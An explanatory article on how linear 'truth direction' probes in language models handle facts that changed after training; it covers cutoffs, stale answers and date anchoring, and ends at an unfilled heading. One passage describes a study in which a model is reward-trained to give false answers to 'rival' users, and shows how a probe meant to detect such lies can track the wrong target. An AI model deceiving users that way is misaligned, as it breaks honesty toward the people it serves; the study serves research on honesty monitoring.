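# How internal truth representations in language models handle facts that changed after training

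## What is a truth direction, and what does it mean for a fact to change after training?

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal state along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers find one by running statements labelled true or false through the model, recording the numbers it computes for each, and fitting a simple classifier to those numbers. The classifier can then score new statements. Researchers are interested in truth directions partly because a tool that reads the model's internal state might detect when the model outputs a statement that it represents as false, which is hard to do from the output alone.

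The statements in these experiments are mostly about facts that don't change, such as which country a city is in. But much of what people ask a language model about does change, such as who governs a country, who coaches a football club or who owns a company. The model's training text ends at some date, and people keep using the model for months or years after that. The standard experiments don't show what a truth direction picks up when a claim was true in that text but has since become false.

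### Activations, layers and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. For every token, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each of the model's layers in turn takes that vector as input and adds something to it. The values of these vectors are the model's activations. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so each token yields 32 vectors of that length. For a statement like "The city of Paris is in France." researchers usually take the vector at the final full stop, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole sentence.

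A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from such a vector. The common form is logistic:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a weight vector of the same length, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The fitted w is the truth direction. Some researchers subtract the average activation first and leave out b, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) do in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

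There is an even simpler recipe, which needs no fitting. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two true statements are at (2, 3) and (4, 1), and two false ones are at (−1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (3, 2) and (0, 1), and their difference is θ = (3, 1). Putting the boundary halfway between the means, at (1.5, 1.5), gives the probe p = σ(3h₁ + h₂ − 6). A new statement at (2, 2) gets σ(2) = 0.88 and counts as true, while one at (1, 1) gets σ(−2) = 0.12 and counts as false.

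Logistic regression on the same four points gives a different direction. Because a straight line can separate these classes perfectly, the fit (if the weights are not regularized) approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between them, which is (1, 1), about 27 degrees away from (3, 1). Both probes classify all four statements correctly, but they disagree about a new statement at (1, 2.5). Logistic regression puts it on the true side, while the difference of means puts it on the false side, with p = 0.38. Perfect accuracy on the training statements does not fully determine how a probe classifies other statements, which matters for any kind of fact that the training statements did not include.

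Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, preferred the difference of means for a related reason. When other features overlap with truth, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from them, so the weights can be a poor estimate of the direction in which the model stores the information.

Papers report a probe's performance as accuracy, which needs a threshold such as p = 0.5, or as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case (here, a true statement) above a random negative one. In the toy example, the true statements score 3 and 7 before the sigmoid and the false ones score −7 and −3. The true statement scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1.0. If we add a false statement that scores 5, the true statement scores higher in five of six pairs,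 and the AUROC falls to 0.83. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost everything backwards. Poulis and colleagues found an AUROC close to 0 when they trained probes on plain city sentences in layers 4 to 10 of Llama and tested them on the same kind of sentence with "not" inserted. In the middle layers, the ranking was no longer reversed.

### What Marks and Tegmark did

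By 2023 several groups had trained truth probes, and the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that some of them failed on sentences containing "not". The probes may have detected something that only correlated with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark tested this possibility on three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), using statements so simple that the models had almost certainly learned whether they were true.

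Their city statements came from a list of world cities with more than 500,000 people, with one true and one false sentence for each. The translation statements gave an English meaning for a Spanish word, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed ambiguous ones by hand. The number statements compared number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine. The city and translation sets also had negated copies, with the labels reversed.

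To choose which activations to probe, they ran the model on two prompts, one ending with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and the other with the claim that Toronto is. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. One group of activations with a large effect was at the statement's last word and full stop, and they took the activations for their probes from there.

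The probes transferred between topics. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together) classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later checked such results against a baseline that uses only the statements' wording, without a language model. On the Spanish translations, the probes scored 0.97 and the baseline scored 0.49, about chance. Other results look weaker after this check. For example, the baseline scored 0.99 within the "larger than" set, presumably because sentences that start with "ninety" are usually true, so a high probe score there is little evidence of a truth direction. A probe trained only on plain city sentences scored 0.37 on the negated ones in the 70-billion-parameter model, which is worse than guessing.

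Marks and Tegmark also had to rule out that the probes were detecting likely text rather than true text. Negated sentences help separate the two, because the most likely way to finish "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth correlated at −0.63 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such datasets, while truth probes trained on both plain and negated statements did well.

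They then added the truth direction to the activations of false statements in the middle of the computation, subtracted it from those of true statements, and measured the change in the model's TRUE or FALSE answer. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they took directions from plain and negated city sentences and tested them on Spanish translations. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse, while the logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and 0.52. This is good evidence that changing the activations along the direction can change the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction to reach its answer, since a large change to the activations can affect the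 answer in ways that don't occur in normal use.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Probes trained on simple facts also failed on statements that require counting, such as how many cities in a list of five are in Germany. A model therefore probably has no single truth direction, and the term is best read as shorthand for the direction a particular probe found at a particular layer with a particular prompt.

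The most important limitation here is that almost all the chosen facts are stable. Sixty-one will always be smaller than seventy-four, and Spanish words keep their meanings for longer than a language model stays in use. Among the printed examples, the closest to an exception is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", which the dataset labels true but which has been disputed since Russia seized the city in 2014. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that with uncontroversial statements they could not distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Because the facts were stable, they also could not have distinguished truth from "true when the text was written".

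### The training cutoff and drifted facts

The training cutoff is the date after which a model has little or no training text. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026, so in December 2026 that model's training text is about seven months out of date.

A single cutoff date is a simplification, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two for each model. The training data cutoff covers the whole range of the text, while the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, these are January 2026 and August 2025. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events and looking for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy answers and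 many refusals in between. The answers of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B got worse in September 2023, most of a year before the cutoff OpenAI declared for it. When asked directly, the model gave its cutoff as September 2021.

The way developers assemble training text partly explains the gap between reported and effective cutoffs. *Dated Data* (2024) traced the gap to imperfect removal of duplicates and to web crawls whose contents do not match the date of the crawl. A model can also learn a little news from after its declared cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), that cutoff may cover only the main training run and not the user feedback that the developer collects afterwards. These discrepancies matter much more for a fact that changed within a few months of the cutoff than for one that changed years after it.

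For the idea of a changed fact itself, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, give a clean definition. Take a fact as an entity and a relation, such as Pennsylvania and its governor, and write a(t) for the correct answer at time t. The fact has drifted if

a(cutoff) ≠ a(now)

Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a cutoff of September 2022, answered "Wolf" when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was governor at the cutoff, but Shapiro had since taken over. A stale answer is one that, like this, was once correct but no longer is. A fact has drifted if its correct answer at the cutoff differs from its correct answer at the date the question asks about, whether or not the model ever learned the old answer. An office that passed from A to B and back to A between those dates has not drifted.

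### Four things a truth probe might follow

An office that changed hands after the training cutoff can serve as an example of all such facts. Suppose A took office in January 2020, the cutoff was in December 2023, B replaced A in January 2025, and someone is using the model in 2026. A probe that performed perfectly on statements about cities and Spanish words could be tracking any of four targets, which differ for statements about this office.

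Present truth, which is what most users care about, is whether a claim is true in the world when someone uses the model. Truth as of training is whether the claim was true in the world at the training cutoff.

The claim that appears most often in the training text can differ from what was true at the cutoff, because text accumulates over the years. If A had taken office only a month before the cutoff, most of the text would still have named A's predecessor. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. They suggest that models develop this encoding because false statements cluster, so a model that detects early on that a passage is unreliable can predict the rest of it better. In a corpus of annotated news articles, two event mentions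 from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods fell at random. Their one-layer toy transformer, trained on artificial sequences with this property, learned to separate true from false linearly. In the toy model, though, "true" means only the attribute that usually follows a given subject, and no part of the mechanism refers to the world outside the text or to a date.

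Finally, a probe might track what is asserted in the current prompt, which includes the conversation and any documents a search tool has fetched. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that preceding sentences shift the output of truth probes, often when those sentences should make no difference. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats agreement with the supplied context as fundamentally different from factual correctness, since an answer that faithfully follows a false document agrees with the context but is factually wrong.

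The table gives each target's verdict. The last column assumes that the prompt contains a 2026 news report that B has held the office since January 2025 and that A held it for the five years before that.

| Claim | Present truth | Truth as of training | What the training text most often asserts | What the prompt asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds the office | False | True | True | False |
| B holds the office | True | False | False | True |
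| A held the office in 2023 | True | True | True | True |
| B held the office in 2023 | False | False | False | False |
| A holds the office in 2026 | False | No verdict | No verdict | False |
| B holds the office in 2026 | True | No verdict | No verdict | True |

The columns disagree on the undated claims, which are present-tense statements that name no date. They all agree on the 2023 claims, and also on city and translation statements, so a truth direction's success on those statements does not show which column it tracks. The verdicts in the last column depend on the prompt. If the news report is replaced with an old web page that names A as the current holder, the first two verdicts flip to match the training columns. If the prompt has nothing about the office, the column is empty.

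In the 2026 rows, the year was still in the future at the cutoff, so "B holds the office in 2026" had no settled truth value then, and the training text contains nothing about it apart from occasional predictions. By contrast, the text contradicts the undated "B holds the office", because it repeatedly names A and an office has one holder. Claims about a company founded after the cutoff also don't appear in the training text. An ordinary probe returns a number between 0 and 1 for all of these claims and cannot indicate when the training text contains nothing relevant.

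*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think the difference matters. They compared invented statements that are very unlikely to appear in training text, such as one about the city of Norminsk, with claims from well-known fiction, such as one about Bikini Bottom. Their probe had separate directions for true, false and neither. In a prompting test, they presented 100 such statements as true before a question and checked whether models still accepted real facts that they had accepted before. With the invented statements, models often stopped accepting more than half of those facts. The familiar fiction generally had a smaller effect.

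The result for invented cities applies only loosely to a newly elected official such as B. B may have been a famous politician for decades before the cutoff, or may not appear in the training text at all. A probe's score for "B holds the office" could well differ between those two cases for reasons unrelated to who holds the office.

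## Can a truth direction follow the present world at all?

A probe can't detect a change that happened after the training cutoff unless information about the change reaches the model or the probe in some other way. This follows from how models and probes compute their outputs, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

### Two worlds with the same past

In the previous section's example, A held the office at the cutoff in December 2023. Two worlds could be identical until then, with B replacing A in January 2025 in one and A staying in office in the other. In each world, someone in 2026 prompts the model with only the sentence "A holds the office" and reads a probe's score.

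1. The training text is the same in both worlds, because people wrote all of it before the worlds diverged.
2. The weights are the same, because they depend only on the training text, the training code and the random numbers that the code draws.
3. The activations are the same, because they depend only on the weights and the prompt.
4. The score is the same, because it depends only on the activations and on the probe, which researchers fitted to the same labelled statements in both worlds.

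But the sentence is true in the world where A stayed and false in the world where B took over, so the probe will be wrong in one of them whichever label it gives.

The argument also applies to nonlinear probes and larger models. A better probe on a more capable model would still compute its score from the same inputs in both worlds, and the model would also answer from the same inputs if someone asked it who holds the office. The first premise is the weakest in practice, because models sometimes learn a little news from after their declared cutoff. In that case, the worlds have to diverge after the last training document relevant to who holds the office.

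Probes can still be useful on current affairs despite this argument. Most facts don't change within a year or two, and for those, a probe that tracks truth as of training also classifies statements about the present correctly. But the probe can't detect which facts have changed.

The argument does not apply if the prompt contains later information or if the weights have changed. If the prompt includes a 2025 news report about B, the prompts differ between the two worlds and the activations can differ too, although whether the truth direction then follows the report is an empirical question. Adding only today's date is not enough, because the date is the same in both worlds. The weights change if, for example, the developer continues training on text from 2025 or edits the fact into the model.

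The last is a prediction that change is likely. Suppose the training text mentions that the office is limited to one five-year term. A took office in January 2020, so a model could represent A's departure by 2026 as probable, and a probe could score "A holds the office in 2026" low. The score would be the same whether A left or stayed, so it would be wrong if A stayed (perhaps after a change to the constitution). Over many offices, though, such predictions could be right much more often than chance.

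### Where truth directions come from

If a truth direction doesn't follow the present world, the way it forms in training may indicate what it follows instead. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. One example is "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Each subject has one correct attribute. In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random.

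A model that detects a wrong first attribute can therefore avoid betting on the answer it has memorized for the second. When there are many possible attributes, the average improvement in predicting the last token approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. A truth direction still emerged at 99% and at 99.9%.

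The toy model detects wrong attributes by a comparison. When it processes a subject, its single layer retrieves the attribute that it has memorized for that subject. When it processes an attribute, the layer subtracts that attribute and retrieves the subject it belongs to. With all coefficients set to 1, subject x followed by attribute y gives the sum

−(subject x) + (subject that y belongs to) + (attribute memorized for x) − (attribute y)

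If y is the memorized attribute, all the terms cancel and the sum is zero. Otherwise, four perpendicular vectors of length 1 remain, so the sum has squared length 4. The layer averages over the two tokens, which halves the sum, and adds the result to a vector of squared length 2 that is present in both cases. The total squared length is 2 for a match and 3 for a mismatch.

Up to this point, no linear probe can separate true sequences from false ones in general. The model then rescales every vector to length 1. Before rescaling, the component that marks the token's position has length 1 for both a match and a mismatch. Afterwards, its length is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for a match and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for a mismatch, so a linear probe can detect whether the statement was true.

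When x is the office, the memorized attribute is A, so A cancels and counts as true, while B leaves a remainder and counts as false. These results stay the same after B takes over in January 2025, because no term in the sum changes.

The order in which the model learned is consistent with this account. In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, the model memorized the attributes within about 1,000 batches and then predicted them confidently even in false sequences. A linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in its memorized answer when the first attribute was wrong.

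Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order when they trained small but ordinary transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual claims. The evidence from large models is more mixed. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, as expected if the model tracks how reliable a passage is. The researchers also examined saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Between step 3,000 and the end of training, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%, and the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. But the two phases overlapped, and there was no sign that rescaling created the separation. The general idea that truth directions build on memorized associations therefore has better support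 than the particular circuit in the toy model.

### Claims that most of the training text treats as true

On this account, a claim that most training documents treat as true should score as true, whatever has happened since. Training could correct for this if it favoured correct text over incorrect text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how far it does, using small transformers trained on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and to every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

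When the errors were random, the share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors all came from one false rule for each type of problem, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% in that model and all the smaller ones. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the solutions. So the models partly filtered out random errors but not these consistent ones, although they did partly filter out another consistent rule in a separate experiment. Outdated text is more like the consistent errors, because the pages that name a former office-holder all name the same person. The comparison is loose, because these were small models doing arithmetic and algebra, and Krestnikov measured their predictions rather than their activations.

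Larger models provide similar behavioural evidence. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) found that a non-negligible share of documents in open training corpora support disputed medical claims, and that models can repeat those claims. More training doesn't reliably help either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models see a prompt containing only obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. During training, the models switched back and forth between what is true and what merely sounds true.

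The majority view in the training text doesn't depend only on how often people have asserted a claim. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) probed claims that people once believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. These claims scored close to ordinary falsehoods on the same topics, even while Llama 3.3 70B was playing historical figures who would have accepted them. Modern text about the aether mostly says that it doesn't exist, which may explain the low scores. The training text contains no such correction for an office whose holder changed after the cutoff.

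### Why success on stable facts doesn't identify the target

This account of training is a reason to expect a truth probe to follow truth as of training, or something close to it. Results on stable facts can't confirm this expectation, because the candidate targets all agree on those facts, as the previous section showed. If two targets give identical labels on every example used for fitting, fitting a probe to either one is the same computation.

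Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which this problem is exact. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the game reassigns the letters on every trial so that they don't give away the bit. Each trial has two labels of interest, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes. They are equal on every ally trial and opposite on every rival trial. Swapping the two classes turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so for any probe fitted on ally trials and tested on rival trials,

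AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on the game with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. A probe for the true bit, fitted on ally trials, then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. The model still represented the true bit, since a new probe fitted on ally and rival trials together reached an AUROC of 1.000 for it on the same activations. The first probe had been tracking something other than the truth, and its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. Its low score for the true bit is therefore not evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

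Probes fitted on ally trials don't always track the prescribed answer. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and in those models the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu tested two probes on the same version of the prompt, one fitted on that version and the other on a reference version. Both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

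Stable facts correspond to the ally trials and drifted facts to the rival trials. Suppose a test set contains only undated claims about offices that have changed hands, each naming either the holder at the training cutoff or the present one. The labels for present truth and truth as of training are then opposite on every claim, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

Including stable facts in the test set hides the difference between tracking present truth and tracking truth at the training cutoff. Suppose a probe gives one high score to every claim that was true at the cutoff and one low score to every claim that was false. If a fraction d of the facts has drifted, and each fact supplies one true and one false claim, the probe's AUROC for present truth is 1 − d (counting ties as half). With one drifted fact in twenty, the AUROC is 0.95, which would look excellent even though the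 probe is wrong about every drifted fact.

Jayabahu's remedy is to fit probes on cases where the candidate targets differ. It has limits even in the game. The combined set had about twice as many examples as the ally set, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The remedy also needs labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model may not have. And because the prompt states the bit, the new probe may be reading a copy of it. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before reaching 1.000, which is some evidence against copying.

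For changed facts, the remedy can help separate what was true as of training from what the prompt asserts, since the model has information about both. Present truth is different because nothing in the training text determines who took office after the cutoff, whereas the prompt in the game always determined the true bit.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when a model may not have the right answer. Lu sampled answers to maths problems and film questions from four models of up to 14 billion parameters, and asked each model whether its own answers were correct. Lu then fitted directions on one subject, using only the answer key as labels, and tested them on the other. The informative cases were those in which the model confidently judged a wrong answer correct or a right answer wrong. In all eight tests, the wrong answers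 judged correct tended to score above the right answers judged wrong, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874.

Lu then tried to isolate correctness by computing the average difference between right and wrong answers separately for accepted and rejected answers. On the same kind of conflicting cases, the resulting direction had an AUROC for correctness below 0.5 in all eight tests. A stale answer resembles a wrong answer that the model accepts, so this result is a reason to doubt that a probe trained on "correctness" labels would flag it. The resemblance is imperfect because Lu's wrong answers had never been right.

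### Relabelling the changed facts

Someone could still try the remedy directly on drifted facts by looking up who holds each office today, relabeling the claims to match and retraining the probe. Suppose they do this for 1,000 offices, using activations of 4,096 numbers. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones, so the retrained probe could give the correct present-day verdict for all 1,000 offices. This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because the information from after the cutoff enters the probe through the new labels, and for those offices the probe only reproduces answers that its makers already had.

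The real test is an office outside the training set. Imagine two worlds in which all 1,000 labelled offices have the same history and only this one differs. The model and the retrained probe are the same in both worlds, and so is the score. The most that the probe can have learned is how likely a change is:

best score for "A holds the office" = 1 − P(the office has changed hands | activations)

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 football coaches have left their posts since the cutoff, that 10 of 100 companies have changed owner, and that the activations show whether a claim is about a coach or an owner but contain no other clue to whether it is still true. The retrained probe would give 0.4 to every claim that a coach is still in post and 0.9 to every claim that an owner is unchanged. Its AUROC for present truth would be 0.77, but it could not tell which coaches had left. With a threshold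 of 0.5, it would mark 150 of the 200 claims correctly, compared with 130 for a probe that marked every claim true, but it would reject the 40 true claims about coaches who stayed.

Real activations may contain better clues, such as how long someone had been in office or whether an election was due. Elbadry and colleagues trained probes to predict such changes directly, and the probes did much better than chance on facts outside the training set. But predicting that A has left doesn't identify A's successor. If the chance of a change is 60%, and the favourite would succeed A in a third of those cases, a well-calibrated probe would give the claim that the favourite now holds the office a score of only 0.2. It would therefore mark the claim as false even when the favourite did take over.

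The learned rates also go out of date. Labels from December 2026 reflect three years of change since the cutoff, and by 2028 more coaches will have left, so the probe's scores for the old holders will be too high. Retraining also makes the probe less useful for honesty monitoring. The new probe gives "A coaches the club" a low score because coaches often leave, even if everything the model learned in training supports the claim. A low score is therefore no longer good evidence that the model represents the claim as false.

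## Which version counts as true when the training text holds several, or none?

So far, "truth as of training" has meant whatever was true at the cutoff. But training text accumulates over the years (see the first section), so it may name several holders of the same office, each in the present tense.

Suppose Z held the office for eight years before A took over in January 2020, and A still held it at the cutoff in December 2023. If people publish the same number of pages about the current holder every year, the training text has eight years of pages about Z and four about A. Z would keep the majority until A had also served for eight years. The amount of text probably grows over time, which favours A. With growth of 30% a year, A would overtake Z after about two and a half years. These numbers are only illustrative, but the most common claim in the training text can be years out of date by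 the cutoff.

### Answers from before the cutoff

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of lag in the models of the time. The researchers used GPT-4 and Wikipedia tables containing dates to produce 20,148 questions that named no year, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored each model's answers against the correct answers for each year using F1, a measure of word overlap, reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

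Llama-2-70B has a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched the correct answers for 2019 best. Its F1 was 17.2 against the 2022 answers and 55.9 against the closest answer from any year. The second comparison is lenient because the average question had more than 15 different answers over the period. Even so, the gap suggests that many answers that were wrong for 2022 had been correct in an earlier year.

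The model had also stored many of the newer answers. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the prompt, along with five examples, raised the 2022 score to 27.4. Finetuning on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, a gain of 62%, although neither the training questions nor the test questions mentioned a year. The training questions were ones the model could already answer correctly for 2022 at least some of the time, and the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages. A control model finetuned on answers from random years did not shift towards more recent answers. Finetuning on the 2022 answers therefore seems to have changed which stored answer the model gave, more than it added new ones. Finetuning to 2019 worked better than finetuning to 2022, presumably because more had been written about 2019 by the time the training text was collected.

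Newer models can still give old answers by default. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on a reform of July 1, 2025, in which Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished its districts. The study counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of 80 old addresses when the question began with "after the 2025 reorganization". At least 20 models passed. Without that phrase, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. Adding an "as of" date later than the reform often brought back the new answers, in the best case for all the addresses.

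The wording may explain part of this, because the plain questions contained the old province's name, and a model could copy it or assume that the user wanted the old map. Phan and Nguyen ran a further test on 80 addresses without the province. With today's date in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and reasoning switched off, ten of twelve models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. However, the addresses still included a district that no longer exists, which also points to the old map.

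A model can also answer correctly about a change such as the reform but get its consequences wrong. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the successor of all 29 absorbed provinces when the question gave no date. But when asked which new ward an old ward now belongs to, they were right only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, respectively, even when the question named the reform. The version a model has stored can therefore differ between levels of detail, and a probe's output could plausibly match the new map for provinces and the old one for wards.

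Models seem to favor the old answer less often for office-holders. Phan and Nguyen report that Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared successive holders of the same position in four open-weight base models. Among the changes they kept for analysis, the models assigned a higher probability to the older holder in only 4.1% to 10.3% of cases, and adding a one-line date made the newer holder more probable in 61% to 81% of those. How often a model favors the old version probably depends on how much text people wrote after the change, so no single lag applies to every fact. A new president gets years of news coverage, while a rural ward that changed province shortly before the training cutoff may get a handful of pages.

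### How a year selects an answer

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives a compact way to describe what a date in the prompt does. A stable fact has a subject s, a relation r and one correct object o. A changing fact also needs an anchor a, here a year:

o = f(a, s, r)

Z held the office in 2018, and A held it in 2022. The model has to retrieve both names and use the year in the claim to choose between them. If the claim gives no year, the outcome depends on the model's default.

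*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) introduces TimeStress, a dataset for testing how reliably models use a date given in the prompt. It contains 2,003 well-known facts, each of which held for more than three years and ended before 2021. The test keeps the question and answer the same and changes only the date. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "Barack Obama" after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998. On average, each fact had 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, given as years, months or exact days.

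The researchers tested 18 models. The five most robust preferred the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons. On a stricter measure, which counts a fact only if the model gets every comparison right, the best model, Google's gemma-2-27b-it, succeeded on 6% of facts.

That figure sounds worse than it is. If the test paired every correct date with every incorrect date of the same type, an average fact had about 270 comparisons. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right would then get them all right for only about 7% of facts. The size of the errors is more worrying. Even among facts for which a model got over 95% of comparisons right, 9% of the wrong dates it preferred were at least three times the length of the correct period away from the middle of that period. For an eight-year presidency, that is at least 24 years from the middle of the term.

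This matters for the dated claims in the first section's table. "A held the office in 2023" is true on all four targets, but a low score on it wouldn't necessarily mean the probe is bad. If the model links the fact only loosely to its dates, a probe could read the model's activations correctly and still give a wrong verdict.

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that pass information about the year to the answer. They concentrated on attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In three chat models, they removed connections one at a time to find which ones mattered for facts with a year, such as South Korea's president in 2004, and which mattered for timeless facts, such as the number of sides of a triangle. A few heads mattered only for the facts with a year. Llama-2-7B had two, in layers 15 and 18.

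They then disabled these heads by setting their output to zero:

| Model | Heads disabled | Probability of correct answer, facts with a year | Probability of correct answer, timeless facts | F1 on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

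The damage was specific to facts with a year. Without the heads, the model often shifted towards an answer correct for a different year. The heads also responded, though less strongly, to indirect dates such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". In one editing test, the researchers recorded the layer-18 head's output on prompts where the model got the year right and added it to a prompt where the model got the year wrong. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct answer for that year.

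The heads are evidently part of the mechanism, but disabling them lowered performance by only three to nine percentage points, so other parts of the model must also carry most of the information about the year. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) describes internal features that may also contribute, which are most active on text about a particular period of one or two years. The pattern was much more irregular in the small Llama 3.2 1B. Both studies used prompts or texts that gave some indication of the period, so they don't show how a model chooses between Z and A without one.

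### What a model treats as the present

The present tense implies a date, and researchers can measure which one. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They defined a model's implied current year as the first year for which the past tense is less probable. Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, it was 2022.

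So these models' use of tense implies a present close to their training cutoff, while Llama 2's answers were typically about three years behind its own cutoff. These measurements come from different models, but both could be true of one model, because it can learn which years take the past tense from any sentence with a year and a verb, but can learn who holds an office only from text about that office. For example, a model could use the present tense for 2022 and still name the office-holder of 2019.

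Models often repeat the year stated in the prompt but use verb tenses that imply a different one. van Adrichem and colleagues finetuned OLMo2-1B, a small open model, on examples with the current year in the system prompt, then tested it with 351 different years in that prompt. The model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time when asked, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The largest shift was in Qwen3.5-27B, which always gave the stated year when asked but matched it in its tenses for only 53.3% of the years tried.

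This fits the Vietnamese results, in which a date in the system prompt often left the old answers in place. It is also a reason to doubt that adding today's date to a system prompt would do much to a probe's score for "A holds the office". (The date alone could never reveal that B had taken over, as the two-worlds argument shows, but it could in principle shift the model from Z to A.)

### Why recently learned does not mean true

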